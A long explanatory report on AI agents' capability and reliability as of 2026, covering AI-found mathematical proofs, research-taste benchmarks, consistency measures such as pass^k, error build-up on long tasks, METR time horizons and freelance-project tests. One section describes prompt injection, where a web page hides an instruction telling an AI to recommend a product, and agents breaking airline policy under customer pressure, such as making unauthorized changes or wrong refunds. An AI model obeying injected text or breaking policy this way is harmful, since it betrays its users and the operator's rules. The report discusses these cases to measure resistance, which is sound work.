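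Mathematicians can't yet identify the main new idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams thinks the proof is too long, broad and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will help elsewhere. He quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof may contain an advance of this kind, or it may combine a huge number of known steps. For now, it is a greater achievement than the 9/4 result but weaker evidence of insight.

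Mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, comparing the two proofs for shared ideas may eventually help.

### Does insight have to wait for memory?

Most of the October results don't fit Newman's view that creative insight would come late because it would depend on long-term memory and on exploring a problem at length. An agent answering a single prompt has no record of earlier sessions unless its harness supplies one, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. The set-up was also simple in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*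 attributes that result to a straightforward query to a chatbot and says experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

Still, a system can do a lot of searching in three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result used between 1 and 20 million tokens. The upper end is far more text than fits in a typical context window, so the system probably had to condense its work or divide it among parallel attempts. Either way, it could have tried and dropped many approaches within one session.

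The hardest problems also seem to have needed more than this. OpenAI said that its October result on the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture also took longer. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. In November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model that isn't public, found a proof on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*). The proof has been checked in Lean, and Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, adds that human experts have read and understood it.

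In the Riemann case, some of the long-term memory may have been Alpöge's own. He had been interested in the problem since he was a student, and he decided which ideas to carry from one setting to the next. Similarly, if OpenAI's model could read the second matrix multiplication preprint while working on the third, it was using a record of earlier work, even if a person supplied it.

Newman's claim looks wrong as a general rule, because models with no long-term memory of a problem have had ideas about it that experts consider new. A weaker version may be true, that the hardest problems need longer exploration and some way of keeping what it finds. These cases can't establish that, because a problem that takes three days will always look harder than one that takes three hours.

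A better test would use the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI reported no result. The same model could try them again, once with notes from its first attempt and once without. If the notes led to many more solutions, memory would be helping with insight.

Even that would only cover mathematics, where exploration is unusual because a mathematician can test an idea by thinking it through, without acting on the world. An agent trying to find out why a product isn't selling has to collect its own evidence, possibly for weeks, before it has anything to have an insight about. Newman's view could be more accurate for that kind of work.

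### Choosing experiments

Open problems come with a clear question, but much of research is deciding what to ask, which experiment to run next, and which proposal is worth a year of work. Researchers often call this judgement "taste". Two tests from 2026 measure it in AI research and give very different results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so differences in programming skill did not affect the result. Models were compared with the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts.

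Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. At that ratio, a result that took an expert 100 hours of computing would take the model about 43. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The measure counts the compute that the experiments use, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in a game. A model can therefore look efficient even if it uses a lot of compute thinking before each experiment. Eight tasks is also a small sample, so the exact figure of 2.3 could change with a different set.

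### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs. Baig et al. estimated that people would agree with the labels on 77%.

The 77% figure reflects how much the experts themselves disagree. A model that scored 77% would be about as good as a person on this test, so 100% isn't a sensible target. Guessing would score 50%, and the best model got a little over a third of the way from there to 77%. Reviewers in the 2024 study of research ideas agreed even less, at 56%.

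With only 92 pairs, 60% is also close to what luck could produce. Flipping a coin for each pair would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about 4% of the time. If ten models all did no better than a coin, the best of them would have roughly a one in three chance of scoring that high.

*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which newer models did no better, with scores near chance and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, below it. A score slightly below 50% could easily be bad luck, whereas a score far below it would mean that the model consistently preferred the proposals that experts liked less. The rerun is good evidence that progress in mathematics and coding doesn't automatically improve scores on this test, but it can't show that the newer models have worse taste than the older ones.

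### Why the two tests disagree

The most important difference is probably that TasteVal gives the model feedback. A model that chooses a poor experiment sees the result and can choose a better one next time, whereas in TASTE it has to predict a proposal's value from the text alone. Mathematicians' problems are closer to TasteVal in this respect, because a failed proof attempt often shows where the difficulty is.

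The two tests also define success differently. TasteVal uses tasks whose results an experiment can measure, while TASTE relies on expert opinion because the value of a safety proposal may depend on how future AI systems behave. A model could disagree with the experts and be right, but nobody would know without carrying out the proposals. Experts' ratings of AI-written ideas dropped sharply once other researchers had tested the ideas.

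The subject matter also differs, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. To test this, researchers could run a small pilot experiment for each proposal in TASTE and show the results to the models and a new group of experts. If the models then agreed with the experts much more often, their main weakness would be in predicting results. If they still did no better than chance, they would be weighing the same evidence differently from the experts.

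## Robust reasoning: repeated, reworded and misleading questions

AI systems that can prove long-open conjectures still sometimes miscount the mugs in a photograph. An agent working alone may base a whole day's work on such a mistake, so its worst answers can matter as much as its best ideas. Robust reasoning stays correct when someone repeats a question, rewords it or adds misleading information. Researchers test it by doing these things and counting how often the answer is wrong.

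### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of customer request, and both succeed 90% of the time overall. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every kind. Agent B always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth. A company can work around B's weakness by sending the tenth kind of request to a person. It can't do that with A, because A may fail on any kind of request.

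*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k") that separates the two. It is the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not customer service, where one failed attempt can send a refund to the wrong account.

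| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@3 (at least one of three succeeds) | 99.9% | 90% |
| pass^3 (all three succeed) | 73% | 90% |
| pass^8 (all eight succeed) | 43% | 90% |

The two agents also need different remedies. Taking the majority answer from three attempts would raise A's success rate to about 97% but leave B's unchanged.

A tester doesn't know an agent's true chance of success and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate is:

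pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 84 of them contain only successes. The estimate for k = 3 is therefore 84/120, or 70%. Cubing the observed 90% would give 73%, but this method's estimates are too high on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the cube by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

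In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a company's database and must follow a written policy. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state and whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight tries, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

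An agent can also be consistent by always failing. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analysis tasks where they must decide whether to go ahead, change course or stop. On 48 tasks where going ahead was right, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and all three times (pass^3) on 31%. On 18 tasks that called for a change of course, both figures were zero. Eleven of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on those tasks, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 11%, or two tasks.

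*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench in Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from success by dividing pass^3 by the success rate on a single try. The result is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed on its next two attempts. This is 81% for Agent A and 100% for Agent B. The ratio ignores tasks that the agent never solves, so it can only be interpreted alongside the success rate.

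Even pass^k can stay the same when an agent's reliability on individual tasks changes, for example if an update makes the agent reliable on ten tasks and unreliable on ten others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore also compares results task by task when the settings change.

### Same method, different question

Changing a question can reveal weaknesses that repeating it would miss. The changes below leave the method of solving the problem untouched.

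| Change | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left? | 18 |
| Wording | After baking 6 trays of 8 rolls, a baker sells 30. How many rolls remain? | 18 |
| Numbers | A baker fills 7 trays with 9 rolls each and sells 25 rolls. How many are left? | 38 |
| Irrelevant detail | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. Five of the rolls are a little smaller than the rest. How many are left? | 18 |

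A model that still answers 18 after the numbers change has probably memorized the original problem. A model that answers 13 to the last question has subtracted the small rolls, perhaps because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers.

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) made this kind of test well known by turning a popular set of school mathematics problems into templates. The models of the time often did worse when only the numbers changed, and adding a single irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. That may have been a fair conclusion about those models, but it poorly describes systems that now produce original proofs.

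Current models also do much better on trick questions. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Claude Fable scored 81.9% and nine people averaged 83.7%, though nine is too few for a precise human baseline. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every tested model, so a newer model has presumably caught up.

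### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest major test, combines repeated questions with altered ones. It tests 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

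The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to pass whole families of questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

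The five leaders all reached 100% when a family needed only one success in four attempts, so they could solve every family but didn't always do so. Their errors were clustered. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only 70% of families. It passed far more, so most of its errors must fall in a small number of families. In this respect it is closer to Agent B than to Agent A, and a user who knew its weak spots could avoid many of its mistakes.

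Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, which explains part of the 73%, but models still made about twice as many errors per image question as per text question. Extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

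The 85.8% therefore understates how reliably the best models reason. A model that misreads the colour of a letter may still reason correctly from the wrong colour. Khoja and Hiscott similarly blamed weak vision for some of the marks GPT-5 missed on reasoning. But an agent that misreads a screen or a chart will still act on the wrong information.

The selection of questions also lowered the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The error rates therefore apply to easy questions that a recent model has missed, and rates on everyday questions are probably lower. The models also worked without web search or code. An agent that could zoom in on the neon sign, or write a short program to count letters, might do better.

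### Did agents become more reliable as they became more accurate?

Agents face other kinds of variation besides reworded questions. A database may return its columns in a different order, or a booking system may stop responding halfway through. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability in four groups, using ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

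| Group | What the measures check |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result on every run? Does it take similar actions, in a similar order, at a similar cost? |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request? |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success rate? Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? |
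| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm would that do? |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tested the agents with five rephrasings of each task, changed data formats and deliberate tool failures. They set randomness to zero in models that allowed it. The same request could still produce different results, because small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can change a model's output.

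Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. The individual measures moved quite differently:

- **Consistency** improved little. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order, and they often failed tasks that they had solved on another run.
- **Robustness** to tool failures and changed formats was already close to the maximum for most models. Rephrased requests still caused trouble for many models, although the newest ones generally did a little better.
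- **Confidence** matched success rates noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. But on GAIA, recent models were no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some were worse.

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the user decide which results to check. Another agent with the same success rate might report 95% confidence before most of its successes and 20% before most of its failures, which would save its user a lot of checking.

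The slow rise in overall reliability partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues calculate it. Their measure of consistent results, for a task with success rate p, is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

This gives Agent A 0.64 and Agent B 1, so it does distinguish them. But it treats success and failure alike, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task still scores 0.64, although its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from almost nothing to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. Another possible reason is that small models fail more consistently.

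Two of the three robustness measures also had little room to rise, which limits how much any overall score that includes them can improve. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, and acknowledge that other choices are possible. A company deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from pass^k and the separate measures than from the overall score. The finding about rephrased requests doesn't depend on the consistency formula, and it is probably the more worrying one for users because they all phrase things differently.

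Errors in a test can also distort its results. Other researchers found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. An agent that gives the right answer to a task with a wrong key fails every time, so it looks both incapable and overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents and their confidence matched their results much better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

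### False statements made with confidence

All agents make mistakes, so it matters whether they can tell when they might be wrong. An agent that knows it is unsure of a date can look it up or ask, rather than confidently stating a wrong date that others, or the agent itself at a later step, will rely on.

Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Scale AI, which helps run the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, says a model with 50% accuracy should be about 50% confident. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for a group of answers and only 15% of them are right, the gap is 75 percentage points. The benchmark's calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count most.

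Most of the models in the benchmark's original results had calibration errors above 70%. They answered few questions correctly but rarely indicated that they were unsure. But the questions were extremely hard, and a model that is overconfident about obscure scholarship may still estimate its accuracy well on ordinary work. The improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found on assistant and airline tasks suggests that newer models are better at this.

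Asking for a confidence figure is also only a partial test. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, agents rated their confidence after finishing a task, but an agent could give a sensible figure when asked and still never mention its uncertainty unprompted. For practical use, a tester would also want to know how often the agent checks a false belief before acting on it.

### Instructions hidden in outside text

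An agent that reads emails or web pages will sometimes encounter text written to mislead it. For example, a product page might include an instruction for AI systems to recommend the product. Researchers call this prompt injection. The user's request and the page both end up in the model's context window, so the model has to recognize that it should read the page but not obey it.

A hidden instruction resembles the extra sentence in the bread roll problem, because neither should change the result. But the sentence about small rolls is designed to be harmless, whereas a hidden instruction comes from someone who wants the agent to fail and can try again. An average over ordinary variations is therefore weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues test only natural variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks.

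A useful test has to measure both how often the agent follows the hidden instruction and how often it still completes the user's task. An agent that refused to read any web page would be safe from hidden instructions but useless for research.

Even a low failure rate can add up, as it does over the steps of a long task. If an agent resists 99% of hidden instructions and meets 100 of them, it has only a 37% chance of resisting them all, assuming each attempt is independent. The average is also misleading if the failures are concentrated on one kind of text, because an attacker who finds that kind can keep using it.

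The closest evidence in Rabanser and colleagues' study concerns customers who try to talk an airline agent into breaking company policy. The study checked whether agents resisted, and also whether they made only authorized changes, verified the customer's identity and charged the right amount. Recent leading models broke these four rules much less often overall, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. A language model judged the violations, so the exact counts may be wrong. The results are encouraging about social pressure, but an agent that resists a pushy customer could still follow an instruction in a document.

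### People make these mistakes too

One objection to all these tests is that people also make mistakes when someone repeats or rewords a question. On Humanity's First Exam, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal. The best models scored 96% to 98%, even though the researchers had dropped any original question that fewer than three of four raters got right.

Nobody has published a human figure to compare with the models' 85.8%, because the raters answered only once. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. People's errors are surely not independent, since someone who understands how to do a task will usually do it correctly again, so the true figure is probably well above 21%. Measuring it would require people to attempt the same families repeatedly.

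People can be less consistent than models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave matching answers to different wordings of the same survey question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. In a US election survey, reversing the order of the answer options reduced the share of people choosing one answer about their interest in politics by 4.4 percentage points. OpenAI's model barely changed, but Mistral's shifted by 10.6 points.

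These are questions of opinion, on which a person may be undecided, so the answers are weak evidence about reasoning. A model can also repeat its answers without being coherent. The remaining model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time but contradicted itself on about 21% of pairs of opposing statements about personality.

Irrelevant details throw people off too, so a model's being thrown off by one doesn't show that it can't reason. But the comparison with people is a much weaker reason to trust an agent with unsupervised work. An employer can often guess which tasks a person will find difficult, but a model's ability to write a proof is a poor guide to whether it can count mugs. Ten copies of the same model are also likely to share weak spots, which makes them less able to catch one another's mistakes than ten clerks, whose weak spots tend to differ.

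## Long tasks: accumulated errors and tests of whole projects

A project can take hundreds of steps, so even an agent that gets 99 out of 100 right is likely to make a mistake, and one wrong figure near the start can spoil everything that depends on it. How far the agent gets depends on how often it makes mistakes and what it does after them.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then:

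p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps.

| Success per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 0.004% |
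| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 90% |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% is barely visible on a benchmark, yet it lets an agent complete tasks twice as long.

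Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they can repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Agents are best at repairing mistakes that are easy to see. A typo in a program usually causes an error message, whereas a wrong guess about what the client wants may go unnoticed until delivery.

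Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. An agent that misreads one column of a spreadsheet may build five more columns from it, and those then need fixing too.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

A long task can fail because the agent lacked knowledge, made a bad plan or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues tested only execution by giving the model the knowledge and the plan. Its context window contained a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" is worth −30, those two turns take the total from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

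All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Without step-by-step reasoning, however, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% or lower per turn would produce that many failures, but the model started out almost perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task needed no extra knowledge.

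To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the model's record of its earlier answers. With a fully correct record, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. Adding errors to the record lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more errors lowered it more. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a correct record, but they too did worse after reading wrong answers that appeared to be their own. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. It probably happens because models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so they make more mistakes after a text full of them.

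Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake, because the agent's record contains no earlier mistakes at that point. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks that can still succeed after a few mistakes, because it makes mistakes occur faster than the agent can fix them.

With explicit reasoning before each answer, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because training had rewarded them for correct answers rather than for continuing the text, or because the harness removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the record helped models that didn't reason, and telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

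Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words' values a model could add up while still getting the right total at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake per 10,000 additions.

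An agent that can run code would add up the numbers with a short program, so the totals matter less than the pattern of errors. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of household tasks, online shopping and general assistance.

A newer study shows that reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models a short version of a problem and a version with twice as many steps, then compared their accuracy on the shared steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when more steps followed. The longer version also needed longer lists in the prompt, which accounted for the largest part of the drop, or about half of it on one of the models. For the other model, the longer lists added only 144 tokens. The extra difficulty was therefore present from the beginning,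 before mistakes had time to build up.

### METR's time horizon

Counting steps works for sums, but real jobs don't divide into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

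1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. Its length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

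The curve has this form:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

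GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the task suite was nearly saturated, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it.

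On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in METR's first study.

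### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

A 50% success rate is a low standard for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The 80% horizon is more useful, and the gap between it and the 50% horizon also gives a clue to how agents fail.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what a constant failure rate would predict in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

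success rate = 2^(−t / h)

This equals 80% when t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The step counts in the first table have the same ratio (22/69 ≈ 0.32).

The measured gap between 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant failure rate would produce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, reports that 80% horizons were 0.17 to 0.25 times as long as 50% horizons. For GPT-5, a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes, 0.18 times its 50% horizon. Agents therefore fail on short tasks more often than their 50% horizon and a constant failure rate would suggest.

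One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, perhaps because the hardest part is working out what to do. Zhao reports that Ord himself moved to this view in 2026. But the same gap can appear when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, with a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 97 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21.

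METR's data suggest that tasks do differ this much. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that when the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve alone is consistent with a falling, constant or rising failure rate within each task.

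Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding four times on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a four-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which this length was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. So making a task longer seems to hurt an agent more than making it repeat the task, whereas a falling failure rate would have the opposite effect.

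This evidence weakens the idea that an agent is fairly unlikely to fail once it has made a good start, but it still doesn't show that agents get worse as they work. It depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length, and on the first hour of a long task being no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiments found a case in which the early steps became harder.

Why agents fail at long tasks matters for how people use them. If the failures come mostly from certain tasks, a company can learn which ones to keep for its staff. If length itself causes the failures, dividing a long job into shorter ones and checking each result before starting the next should help more.

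### What the horizon leaves out

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. Its enlarged January suite still had relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models (METR, 2026). The November update added longer tasks, but its full title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

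Equal ratios of time don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows that GPT-5's horizon of more than two hours is much longer than the tasks it could do without anyone needing to check the work.

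The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times were used for comparison were new to each project. METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project well. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The November update included some work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

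Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For the same models, 80% horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the companies' own 80% horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

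Those ratios compare internal work with an extrapolation, not with METR's own measurements. The internal work may also include impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses, and these would lower an agent's success rate on tasks of every length. Still, such requests alone would not easily explain a gap this large, and its direction is consistent with METR's warnings about messy work.

### Whole freelance projects

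*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. Because the projects were paid work, the index is closer to a real job than most tests are. It also avoids converting difficulty into time.

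The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver a complete result. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The main score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit for nearly finished work.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5%, or 6 projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these figures for models of late 2026:

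| Model | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. With a sample of that size, chance could move the score by about six points either way, far less than its lead over the other models. Despite the very large rise in 13 months, a client couldn't simply hand over 41% of all freelance work, because the client wouldn't know in advance which projects would succeed and would have to check every result.

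The improvement was smaller on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work that Anthropic lists on the same page. Fable 5.1 met 61.5% of the requirements and Fable 5.2 met 66.1%. A small improvement in the parts of a project can greatly increase the number of projects without a serious fault, much as a small gain per step does in the formula. This may not explain the difference between the two results, though, because the tests use different tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee.

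Mazeika and colleagues also examined why the agents of 2025 failed. The faults were mostly of four kinds:

- **Unusable files:** a file is corrupted, empty or in the wrong format.
- **Missing parts:** a video is far too short, or some of the requested files aren't there.
- **Poor quality:** everything is there, but the work is below a professional standard.
- **Inconsistency:** parts of the work don't match, as when a house changes shape between two views of it.

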